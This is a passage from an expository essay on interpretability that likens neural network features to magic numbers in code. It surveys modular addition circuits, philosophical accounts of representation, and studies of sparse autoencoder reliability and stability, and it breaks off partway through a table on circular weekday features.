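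Zhao and colleagues describe a larger family of such changes, in which one list stretches while the other shrinks to compensate. In these spaces, as in the residual stream, it is a mistake to ask what the first entry means. The two-unit network cannot be rotated in this way because ReLU acts on each of its two entries separately.

### Which kind of magic number each one is

We can use these tests to compare the numbers in and around a network with the three kinds of magic number: quantities with a reason, arbitrary codes, and tuned values whose reason nobody wrote down.

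| Number | Nearest kind | Where to look for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Token number | Arbitrary code | The vocabulary list |
| Neuron index | Arbitrary code | The neuron's weights and activations |
| SAE latent index | Arbitrary code | The latent's direction and activations |
| Weight | Tuned value | The other weights it works with |
| Activation | None of the three | The input, and the variable it belongs to |
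| Hyperparameter | Usually a tuned value | The people who chose it |

A language model handles each piece of text as a token number. These numbers are easy to look up in an open model because its developers publish a list of which number goes with which piece. A reader of `order.status == 3` would want the same kind of key. The number 31164353 for the Golden Gate latent is just as arbitrary, but nobody had a key for it until researchers started to write one, and another training run might have produced a different set of latents.

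Activations are values of variables, not magic numbers. The 10 in the cheese network, for example, is a variable's value for one customer. Programmers name a variable, such as price, but not the individual values it takes, such as £29 and £35.

Hyperparameters are the settings that people choose before training, and they are the only numbers in the table that somebody typed in because they wanted that value. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each training step moves the weights. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used 0.001, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) used 0.00075 for one network design and 0.00025 for another. Code normally gives such a setting a name, but a reader of `learning_rate = 0.00075` still can't see why it isn't 0.0008. The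 same is true of 0x5f3759df, the constant in the inverse square root trick. Other hyperparameters follow from each other, like the 53 in the shuffling program. Nanda and colleagues split 128 dimensions equally among four attention heads, so each head has 32.

The weights also resemble 0x5f3759df, except that no programmer ever had a reason for them. One can still ask why a weight works and how training produced it. None of the network's own numbers fits neatly into the category of quantities with a reason. The best candidates are combinations of numbers, like the 6 in the cheese network, which a reader has to work out before naming them.

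### Adding numbers on a circle

The price list in the cheese network was known in advance. Nanda and colleagues did the harder job of working out what a network computed from its trained weights. Their network, a transformer with a single layer, added two whole numbers modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

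The network received the two numbers as tokens and had to choose among 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those but did badly on the rest. It answered nearly all the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

The first set of weights is a table that gives each of the 113 inputs a list of 128 numbers, 14,464 in all. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a series of numbers into waves, and found that the table consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies. The later parts of the network made significant use of five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

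A frequency of 14 means that the wave repeats 14 times as the input runs through all 113 numbers. Its sine and cosine place each number on a circle, with each number 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees, past the one before. The number 100 is at 140.2 degrees and the number 50 is at 70.1 degrees. These angles add up to 210.3 degrees, which is the position of 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113. No separate step is needed to find the remainder, because adding 113 to a number moves it round the circle exactly 14 times, back to the same point.

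A network has no direct way to add angles, because it stores their sines and cosines. But trigonometry supplies the formulas. With $w = 2\pi k/113$ for frequency $k$,

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The network then needs a score for every possible answer $c$, and a third formula provides it:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

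This score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high. For 100 + 50, the wrong answer 29 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores a total of 5, while 29 scores about 1.4, so the network can easily distinguish them.

The trained numbers fit these formulas well. In the first formula, the two products have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. In one direction that Nanda and colleagues read from the neurons, the coefficients for frequency 14 were 44.6 and −43.6. The third formula, with one coefficient for each frequency, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's more than 1.4 million scores (113 answers for each of the 12,769 pairs).

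They also tested the explanation by changing the network. A formula with a single frequency could mostly describe 433 of its 512 neurons, and replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the error by only 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores seriously harmed the network's performance. The error fell by 70 per cent when everything except those five was removed, so the rest was mostly noise.

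One neuron in the network has a frequency of 42. Somebody who collected the inputs that activate it most strongly, as researchers do for latents, would have a list of pairs of numbers and might eventually come up with the label "frequency 42". That label is correct and a useful step, but it does not explain why a network for adding numbers should contain waves at all. The reader needs the three formulas to understand that, just as a reader of `sqrt(b*b - 4*a*c)` needs the derivation of the 4.

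There is no deep reason why the network uses 42. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with different random starting weights, and all four used the same method with other frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53. A frequency is therefore partly an arbitrary code, although a network needs a set whose near misses fall in different places.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the frequencies come from in a simpler, two-layer network. Each neuron starts with several frequencies, and one comes to dominate during training. That frequency happens to start out strong, with its incoming and outgoing waves well aligned, so it grows exponentially faster than the others. For these networks, researchers can therefore explain both why the frequencies work and how training arrived at them. No one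 has as full an explanation for 0x5f3759df.

### What later studies changed

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circles as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of waves in networks that read their inputs one after another. Researchers have disagreed much more about how a network gets from the circles to the answer than about the circles themselves.

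*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the method of adding angles the Clock and described a second method, the Pizza, in networks with a simplified form of attention. The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two inputs and computes the answer from its direction. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, so the Pizza cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles that fail on different pairs of inputs. When Zhong and colleagues left their Pizza network only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent with three.

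There was also a gap in the original explanation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, pointed out that Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues found an answer for Pizza networks. Each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

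$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{relu}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

Here $k$ is the frequency multiplied by 2π/*p*, where *p* is the modulus (59 in their networks). The right-hand side is the score from before, apart from the factor of two thirds. A neuron's weights determine the position ($\phi$) and width of its rectangle. This explains individual neurons in more detail than anything Nanda and colleagues had found, but the explanation is about the whole group, because one rectangle gives almost no information about the sum of two numbers.

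Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then questioned whether the Clock and the Pizza are different methods. They studied 703 trained networks and the two examples that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both examples, the neurons with a given frequency received the same pattern of inputs, a flat disc, which is the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". The circles and the frequencies are not in dispute, but if this conclusion is right, the best-known name for what these networks do is wrong for the networks that inspired it.

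*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a description that covers both. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the groups overlap at the right one. In the example above, frequency 14 could hardly separate 37 from 29, but frequency 35 ruled out 29. The paper compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that 10 is the only positive number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

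Even the sines may be an idealisation. He and colleagues found that cosine curves fitted their networks' weights almost perfectly, but *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports weights closer to square waves, which jump between two values. Some of the paper's networks were trained on data with so many wrong answers that they reached only 0.40 per cent accuracy. The researchers extracted the phases of the waves, meaning how far each one is shifted along, and used them to build clean networks, which reached 95.8 per cent. The trained weights had therefore contained a nearly correct method for adding that the original networks' accuracy didn't reveal.

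The explanation has not carried over easily to other tasks. McCracken and colleagues recount that researchers extended the angle-addition explanation to networks that combine permutations (ways of reordering a list), but a later team found a different mechanism in networks trained under identical conditions. Nanda and colleagues could recognise the formulas for addition in the weights because they are standard trigonometry, but *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some other modular operations have no known formula to compare a network with.

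## Can a feature have a meaning if nobody gave it one

The strongest objection to comparing features with magic numbers may be that nobody wrote the features. The programmer who typed 1.05 into the shop's code knew what it was for but didn't explain it. Nobody typed the circles into the modular addition network, and nobody at Anthropic decided that one direction in Claude 3 Sonnet should correspond to the Golden Gate Bridge. If a feature never had an author, nobody omitted an explanation, and there may be none to recover. People who label latents could be reading meanings into them instead of finding them.

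The objection mixes a point about blame with a point about content. It is right about blame. Kernighan and Ritchie could complain about a buried 300 because the programmer knew what it meant and could have written that down in a few seconds. The people who trained Claude 3 Sonnet had no such explanation to write down. One can still criticise a company's decision to rely on a system it doesn't understand, but that is a different complaint from careless writing.

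On content, the objection assumes that a thing can only mean something if somebody meant something by it. Biology has a well-known counterexample.

### A code without an author

Nobody wrote the genetic code, but biologists have deciphered all of it. Cells build proteins by reading a molecule called messenger RNA three letters at a time. Its four letters, U, C, A and G, can form 64 triplets, or codons. Of these, 61 each stand for one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and the other three mark the end of a protein. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei made RNA that contained only the letter U, added it to the contents of broken-up bacteria and got a chain made only of the amino acid phenylalanine. This showed that UUU stands for phenylalanine. By 1966 researchers had worked out the other codons.

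This question had a right answer, since the chain could have turned out to be lysine. But the letters UUU don't resemble phenylalanine. The assignment depends on other molecules in the cell, which recognise a codon and bring the matching amino acid. The code differs where those molecules differ. UGA normally ends a protein, but in human mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply most of its energy, it stands for the amino acid tryptophan. A codon is therefore much like the 3 that stands for a shipped order in the shop's program, because the meaning of each depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

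This shows that a code needs no author, but not that latent 31164353 means the Golden Gate Bridge. A codon stands for a molecule that the same cell attaches a moment later, and a sceptic could call the whole process chemistry and the word "code" a figure of speech. The bridge is in California, and Claude 3 Sonnet has only ever received text and pictures. Anyone who thinks the latent is about the bridge has to explain how it can be about something so far away.

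### Learning as a compiler

Steele's essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* answers the objection with a version of Olah's comparison between a network and a program without source code: "Learning is a compiler whose source is data." In this comparison, the training data are the source code and the weights are the binary. Steele grants that nobody can write the weights by hand, but points out that this doesn't mean nobody can understand them. Engineers who have lost the source of an ordinary program use a decompiler, which turns the binary back into something like source code.

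The formulation is especially useful for names. An engineer reading a decompiled program usually has to make up names for its variables. If the engineer writes `amount` where the original had `price`, the new name may still be correct. That depends on what the program does with the number, which the engineer can check without asking the author.

The word "source" doesn't quite fit a neural network. Source code sets out the steps of a computation, whereas the training data of the modular addition network were about 3,800 sums with their answers, such as 100 + 50 = 37. None of them contains a sine or a cosine, and somebody who recovered them all would still not know how the network adds. A compiler also normally turns the same source into the same program, but Nanda and colleagues got different frequencies when they started from different random weights. Steele acknowledges that the source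 "never existed as text at all". A decompiler for networks would therefore have to write the explanation for the first time, and we need a way to tell whether that explanation is right.

### Four accounts of one latent

Philosophers have written a lot about what makes a brain state about one thing rather than another. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this work to neural networks. He writes that most of the theories rely on what a state carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. The Golden Gate latent is a convenient test because its label is so good.

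Fred Dretske's account starts from information. Smoke carries information about fire because the two go together, and the latent carries information about the bridge because it is active on texts and pictures of the bridge. Interpretability researchers rely on this idea whenever they collect the inputs that activate a latent. But the latent also responds weakly to similar bridges, so perhaps it carries information about "the Golden Gate Bridge or something like it". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that Dretske's notion of information is strict, since a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. On that definition the latent could never give a false alarm, because when it fired at a different bridge it would not be carrying information about the Golden Gate.

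Information is also too common to determine what a feature means. If older customers at the cheese shop tend to buy more cheese, the cheese network's activations carry information about a customer's age, even though the network only computes a price. Apollo Research's post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes this point about SAEs, which are trained only on activations. SAEs may find "features of the activations", which are patterns that come from the data, when researchers want "features of the model", which the model's computations use.

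Ruth Millikan argues that a state is about whatever it was selected to be about. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. In a network, training selects by keeping weight changes that reduce error. A direction that is active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge helps the network predict words such as "Francisco" and "fog". If training strengthened the direction for that reason, the direction is about that bridge, and a strong response to another bridge is a mistake in the same sense that an irregular heartbeat is a fault. Selection thus provides a standard of correctness, as the programmer's intention did for the 1.05.

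It is less clear which selection process counts. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that developers train a model in several stages with different goals, and that models also pick up tasks from examples in the prompt, which may or may not count as selection. Developers also drop unsuccessful models and keep the others. An SAE adds another training process. Training selected Claude's weights for predicting text, but the SAE's training picked out latent 31164353, and that training rewarded reconstructing activations with few active latents.

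We can also look at what the latent does. When Templeton and colleagues forced its activation up, Claude described itself as the bridge, which suggests that the later layers treat this direction as having to do with the bridge. Chalmers thinks that use works better than information for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy, but that it often leaves the content indeterminate. For example, another latent in the same SAE is labeled "sycophancy" because it is active when the model flatters people. It might represent the concept of sycophancy, but a person can be a sycophant without having that concept, so the latent might just be part of the mechanism that produces flattery.

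Donald Davidson and David Lewis both assigned content by interpreting the whole system. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl but nothing about his mind, and have to "solve for the rest", meaning his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Davidson's interpreter has only Karl's behaviour to go on. In both versions, the interpretation that makes the best sense of everything Karl does determines the content of each of his states. On this view, the latent is about the bridge if reading it that way helps make sense of Claude as a whole. Davidson's version can't assign content to single latents, because two networks could behave identically and differ inside. Lewis's version can, but several interpretations might make equally good sense.

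All four accounts support the label "Golden Gate Bridge", give or take some other bridges. They come apart in less convenient cases.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding combines information and use into criteria that researchers can test. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about that property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

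Take the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, prefers "waves" to "wave", perhaps because it represents the subject as singular. To test for information, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier that tries to read "singular" or "plural" off the activations, and then try it on new sentences. If half the subjects are singular, the uncertainty $H(Z)$ about a subject's number is 1 bit. The probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, is at least as large as the uncertainty $H(Z \mid h)$ that remains once one knows the activations $h$. If the error is 0.2 bits, then

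$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \ge 1 - 0.2 = 0.8$$

so the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is singular.

The test for use is to remove that information and see whether the model does worse. After the change, BERT should assign "wave" and "waves" about the same probability. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activations, so Harding requires the change to make every plausible probe less certain. The change should also preserve the other information in the activations, such as the grammatical structure of the sentence, which is difficult because the same activations carry all of it. The steering experiment on the Golden Gate latent is incomplete evidence by this standard. Templeton and colleagues showed what happens when one adds a lot of the direction, but Harding's test would also require removing it and checking whether Claude gets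 worse at passages about the bridge.

The misrepresentation criterion is meant to explain failures. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher blames this on BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. The explanation only makes sense if activations can be wrong about a word. However, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the criterion redundant for its own purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it and also objects to tying representation to a particular task. The disagreement matters for labels because, if a latent can't be wrong, a researcher who finds it active on a different bridge has to widen the label. After enough exceptions, the label would only list everything that activates the latent.

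Some networks do well on such tests. Chalmers describes a network that was trained to play the board game Othello but not explicitly trained to keep track of the board. A probe could detect from the network's activations whether there was a black piece on square e4. When researchers changed the activations from "black" to "white", the network made moves that suited a white piece there, although the actual game had not changed.

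### A concept is only part of a thought

Chalmers argues that even a correct label may leave out what people most need to know. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents a war, the war could be a prediction or a goal. He would like researchers to build a "thought logger" that records entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess", along with the model's judgments and its confidence in each.

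Steele reports an experiment that shows these parts can be separate. A capable model that is told Anna believes the cup is blue when it is really red can answer correctly about both her belief and the real cup. Steele found that the place where the model stores a colour does not indicate whose view it is. A separate part selects Anna's belief or reality, depending on the question, and changing that part switches the answer without changing the stored colour. The label "blue" would be correct for such a stored value but would not show whether the cup is blue.

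Magic numbers rarely have this problem, because the reader can see the rest of the line. In `total = price * SALES_TAX_MULTIPLIER`, the name only has to identify the number, and the code shows that the price is multiplied by it. A list of active latents is more like a list of the names in a program without the code that uses them.

### The same network by chance

The cheese network has six numbers: two incoming weights, two outgoing weights and two offsets. If somebody drew each one at random from the whole numbers between −5 and 5, the chance of getting exactly that network would be one in 11⁶, or about one in 1.8 million. A computer drawing numbers this way could produce it by accident in an afternoon. For a language model with a billion 16-bit weights, the chance is one in a number with about 4.8 billion digits, but an accidental copy is still possible in principle.

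Suppose a network identical to the trained cheese network arose by chance. Given the same weights of cheese, the two compute the same activations and the same prices, so accounts based on information or use treat them alike. Lewis's account does too, if it considers only how Karl works now. On Millikan's account, the chance network represents nothing, because nobody and nothing selected it. Davidson held a similar view about people. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact copy of him. He thought the copy's words would mean nothing because it had never learned them, even though his friends would notice no difference.

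The network's history doesn't matter for predicting the price of five kilos, but it does matter for calling something a mistake. If both networks had an offset of −5 instead of −4, the discount would start too late. The trained network would then be wrong about the shop's prices, but the chance network wouldn't be wrong about anything, at least until a shop installed it. The same is true of code. If random typing happened to produce `total = price * 1.05`, the number wouldn't be a tax rate until a shop used the line to charge sales tax.

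Identical weights can also mean different things depending on where they are used. A taxi firm that charges £6 a mile for the first four miles and £5 after that could use the cheese network unchanged, and the 4 would then be a distance. A commenter on Apollo Research's post concludes that nobody can judge from its weights whether a classifier that separates A from B is safe without knowing what A and B are.

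Philosophers call the general view externalism. Chalmers suggests that researchers can either include facts about the surroundings when they interpret a network or settle for "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the network. The narrow content of the 4 would be something like "the amount at which the rate changes". Whether the 4 means kilos or miles depends on who uses the network, so the premise that a number stands for something definite is true only of a number in a particular setting.

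### Latents from transformers that never learned anything

Researchers have built a less extreme version of the chance network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the trained weights with random ones. They then trained SAEs on the activations of five versions:

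| Version | Weights | Embeddings (the number lists for tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised except embeddings | Random | Trained |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | Trained | New random list each time a token occurs |

Each SAE had 64 latents for every entry in the activation vector, with 32 active at a time, and was trained on 100 million tokens. For 100 latents from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label and used it to judge which words in new passages had activated the latent. The labels for random transformers did about as well as those for trained ones, and both did far better than those for the control. The pattern held across model sizes and SAE settings, and for two of the models when the SAEs were trained on a billion tokens.

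The control suggests a simpler explanation for this result, which seems to undermine the idea that labelled latents reveal what a network has learned. In a random transformer, the word "Stark" still has the same list of numbers every time it occurs, and the random layers scramble that list without losing the information in it. In one fully randomised model, a latent's strongest examples were Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Another latent responded to both Hans Christian Andersen and Christian leaders. These latents respond to a token regardless of its meaning. The automatic labeller still assigned a meaning to the first latent, with a label about "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

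The triangle of features A, B and C shows why random layers can leave so much structure intact. If a layer doubles every horizontal coordinate, the three arrows become (2, 0), (−1, 0.87) and (−1, −0.87). The triangle is lopsided, but an SAE can still look for the three arrows. Heap and colleagues show that multiplying by weights preserves superposition in this way, and they found some signs that random networks also make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect explains their main result.

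Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not capture. In trained models, latents in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, but in random models they still respond to only one or a few. When a latent in a random model did respond to many tokens, its label tended to fit badly. Some latents in trained models responded to many tokens and still matched their labels, as expected if they track a topic rather than a word. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score is poor evidence that SAEs have learned something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

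Most of the replies made the same argument. *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion, compared the result to a study in which a brain scanner seemed to detect activity in a dead salmon. One commenter there attributed the scores to "activates on this token" being the easiest kind of label to get right. The same commenter recalled that Bricken and colleagues had tried an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. They got many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "nature", but could not make much sense of the others. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* analyzed 3.5 million latents from five models and found that single-token latents are concentrated in the first layer, which also fits this explanation.

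The single-token reply doesn't remove the doubts about the scores, and a later experiment added to them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained transformer and made part of the SAE random instead. In one version, they fixed the latents' directions at random and trained only the rest of the SAE. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of them, although their reconstructions of the activations accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation.

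Better measures may be possible. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for an image model with an untrained SAE and with random activations. A common measure of whether each latent responds to one thing gave them all similar scores, but scores based on matching latents to concepts people had marked in the images were much lower without training.

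The "Stark" latent carries information, and "the token Stark" accurately describes it. But it fails Harding's test for use, because a random transformer predicts text very badly with or without the latent, which leaves no successful performance for the latent to explain. A label that matches a feature's activations is therefore not enough to show that the feature means something in a trained model. Researchers also have to show that the model uses the feature, as they did for the pieces on the Othello board.

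## Can a network's features be listed one by one

The researchers who edited the Othello network knew what to look for, because an Othello board has 64 squares and each is black, white or empty. Nobody has a comparable list of what to look for in a language model. The argument about magic numbers depends on one, since its second premise is that people can separate a number from the rest of the system and list it.

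An enumerated type such as `CardSuit` is the tidiest list in code. Its values are mutually exclusive and discrete, so nothing lies halfway between clubs and diamonds. The list is also complete, so a programmer who has handled all four suits need not worry about a fifth. Biologists could be just as confident about the genetic code once they had worked through all 64 codons.

Many interpretability researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would provide a list of a network's features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, quote the aim to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might allow people to check that a model will never lie. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set, apart from the order of its units), complete (it leaves nothing out) and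 atomic (no unit is a combination of others).

An enumerated type doesn't have to be unique or atomic, because a programmer makes it up. One programmer may describe a pack of cards with 4 suits and 13 ranks and another with a single type of 52 cards, and both programs will work. Uniqueness and atomicity matter only when someone is trying to find the list that a network already uses. The values of an enumerated type exclude each other, but nobody expects features to do so. A passage about reaching the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset involves a bridge, a city and a time of day, and hundreds of latents can be active at once. Features are more like a set of flags in code, such as bold, italic and underlined, which a word processor can switch on in any combination.

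### Six entries or nine

Leask and colleagues use a simple example to show why a larger dictionary may be less atomic than a smaller one. Suppose a network represents an object's colour (red, green or blue) and shape (circle, square or triangle). A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A large SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with a single latent.

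Both dictionaries reproduce the activation perfectly, but the penalty in the loss favours the larger one. If the directions for "blue" and "square" have length 1 and are at right angles, the activation for a blue square is their sum, which has length √2, or about 1.41. The small SAE uses one unit of each direction, so its penalty is 2. The large SAE uses 1.41 units of "blue square", so its penalty is 1.41. Training will therefore produce latents for the nine combinations if the dictionary has room for them, even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately. A researcher who searches the larger dictionary for "blue" will find three latents, each for blue combined with a different shape.

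Something similar happens in real dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, this latent split into three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Leask and colleagues found that latents also combine. Some latents in their larger SAEs closely resembled several latents in a smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

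A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the dictionary of another SAE to break its latents into parts. One meta-SAE was trained on the 49,152 directions that an SAE had learned from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It had 2,304 entries of its own and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the latent for "Einstein" from entries that included scientists, Germany and famous people, and the latent for rugby from entries for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R.

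These pieces are informative. GPT-4o-mini, shown only their labels, picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the pieces don't fully describe the latent. "Famous German scientist" describes Max Planck as well as Einstein, and the meta-SAE accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. The 2,304 entries aren't necessarily atomic either, since somebody could train a third SAE on them.

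### What a small dictionary misses

If features only split and combined, a small dictionary would be coarse but complete. Leask and colleagues tested this by training eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, on the same layer of GPT-2. They then moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching.

If adding a latent from the larger SAE improves the smaller SAE's reconstructions, the latent contains information the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstructions get worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and it is now counted twice, so the new latent has to replace the old one. The cosine similarity between the latents' directions is a good guide to which will happen. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE usually turned out to be new.

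By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were missing from the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE's average error exceeded the other's by 0.48 when the "make sure" latent was inactive and by 0.77 when it was active, so lacking this latent did increase the smallest SAE's error.

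The error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304 and was still falling at the last doubling, so none of the eight dictionaries was complete. The larger ones also contained more combinations. Making a dictionary bigger adds missing entries but can replace simple ones with combinations, so size alone doesn't produce a canonical list.

### Two dictionaries from the same data

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, which a computer generates from a number called a seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if the cosine with its partner was at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the latent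 and the direction it adds to the copy.

Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model shared only 42 per cent of their latents. The figure was 30 per cent for SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine SAEs of Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

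Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored well on an automatic test. The latent paired with it in the second SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would not have known that the legal latent was missing.

The disagreement also depends on the SAE's design. SAEs that use ReLU and a penalty share more latents than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token and set the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as the list of features the model uses.

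A larger study makes the disagreement look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42 per cent, because they used a different model and layer and compared only the directions that latents add to the copy. About half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the SAEs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

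Removing the stable latents harmed the copies and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9 per cent of their automatic labels, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs occupied much the same region of activation space, even though their individual directions differed. They reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and nearly every SAE found them. The other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs found the plane but split it into different directions, so one SAE's latent in that plane reappeared in another SAE only about a quarter of the time.

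Longer training doesn't remove the instability. The unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens. Agreement between seeds is still a useful test, because it detects a difference between trained and random weights that Heap and colleagues' labelling scores did not. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, few latents were stable, although some still had labels that scored well.

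### Weekdays on a circle

Each feature described so far is a single direction that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. Programmers would normally represent the days of the week with an enumerated type, from `MONDAY` to `SUNDAY`. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days in a circle, and do the same with the months.

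Seven days spaced evenly around a unit circle are about 51.4 degrees apart. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). The horizontal coordinate is the same for both, so it has no sensible name of its own, and neither does the vertical one. The coordinates mean something only as a pair. Engels and colleagues call such features irreducible because they don't split into independent one-dimensional features.

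A circular arrangement suits sums such as "five days after Saturday". Saturday is five steps after Monday, and five more steps wrap around past Monday to Thursday, as in the modular addition network. The researchers found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles for such sums.

An SAE can still give each day of the week its own latent, but the resulting list would not show that Sunday is next to Monday. In code, an enumerated type that numbers the days from 0 to 6 does show their order, as long as the programmer wraps around from 6 to 0.

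The circle also includes positions between the days. Engels and colleagues found that the activation for "Monday" moved slightly towards Sunday when the text mentioned an early hour and towards Tuesday when it mentioned a late one. If the network used these positions to represent time, the days would not be discrete values. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this possibility on Llama 3.1 8B, with further checks on two other models.

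Researchers first took the activation for a day at an early layer, moved it steadily around the circle, and watched the model's output. The output changed little near each day's point on the circle and quickly between points. The same movement at a late layer changed the output more smoothly, but little of the network comes after a late layer to respond to the movement.

They then looked for anything that might occupy the gaps:

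| What might lie between two days | What happened |
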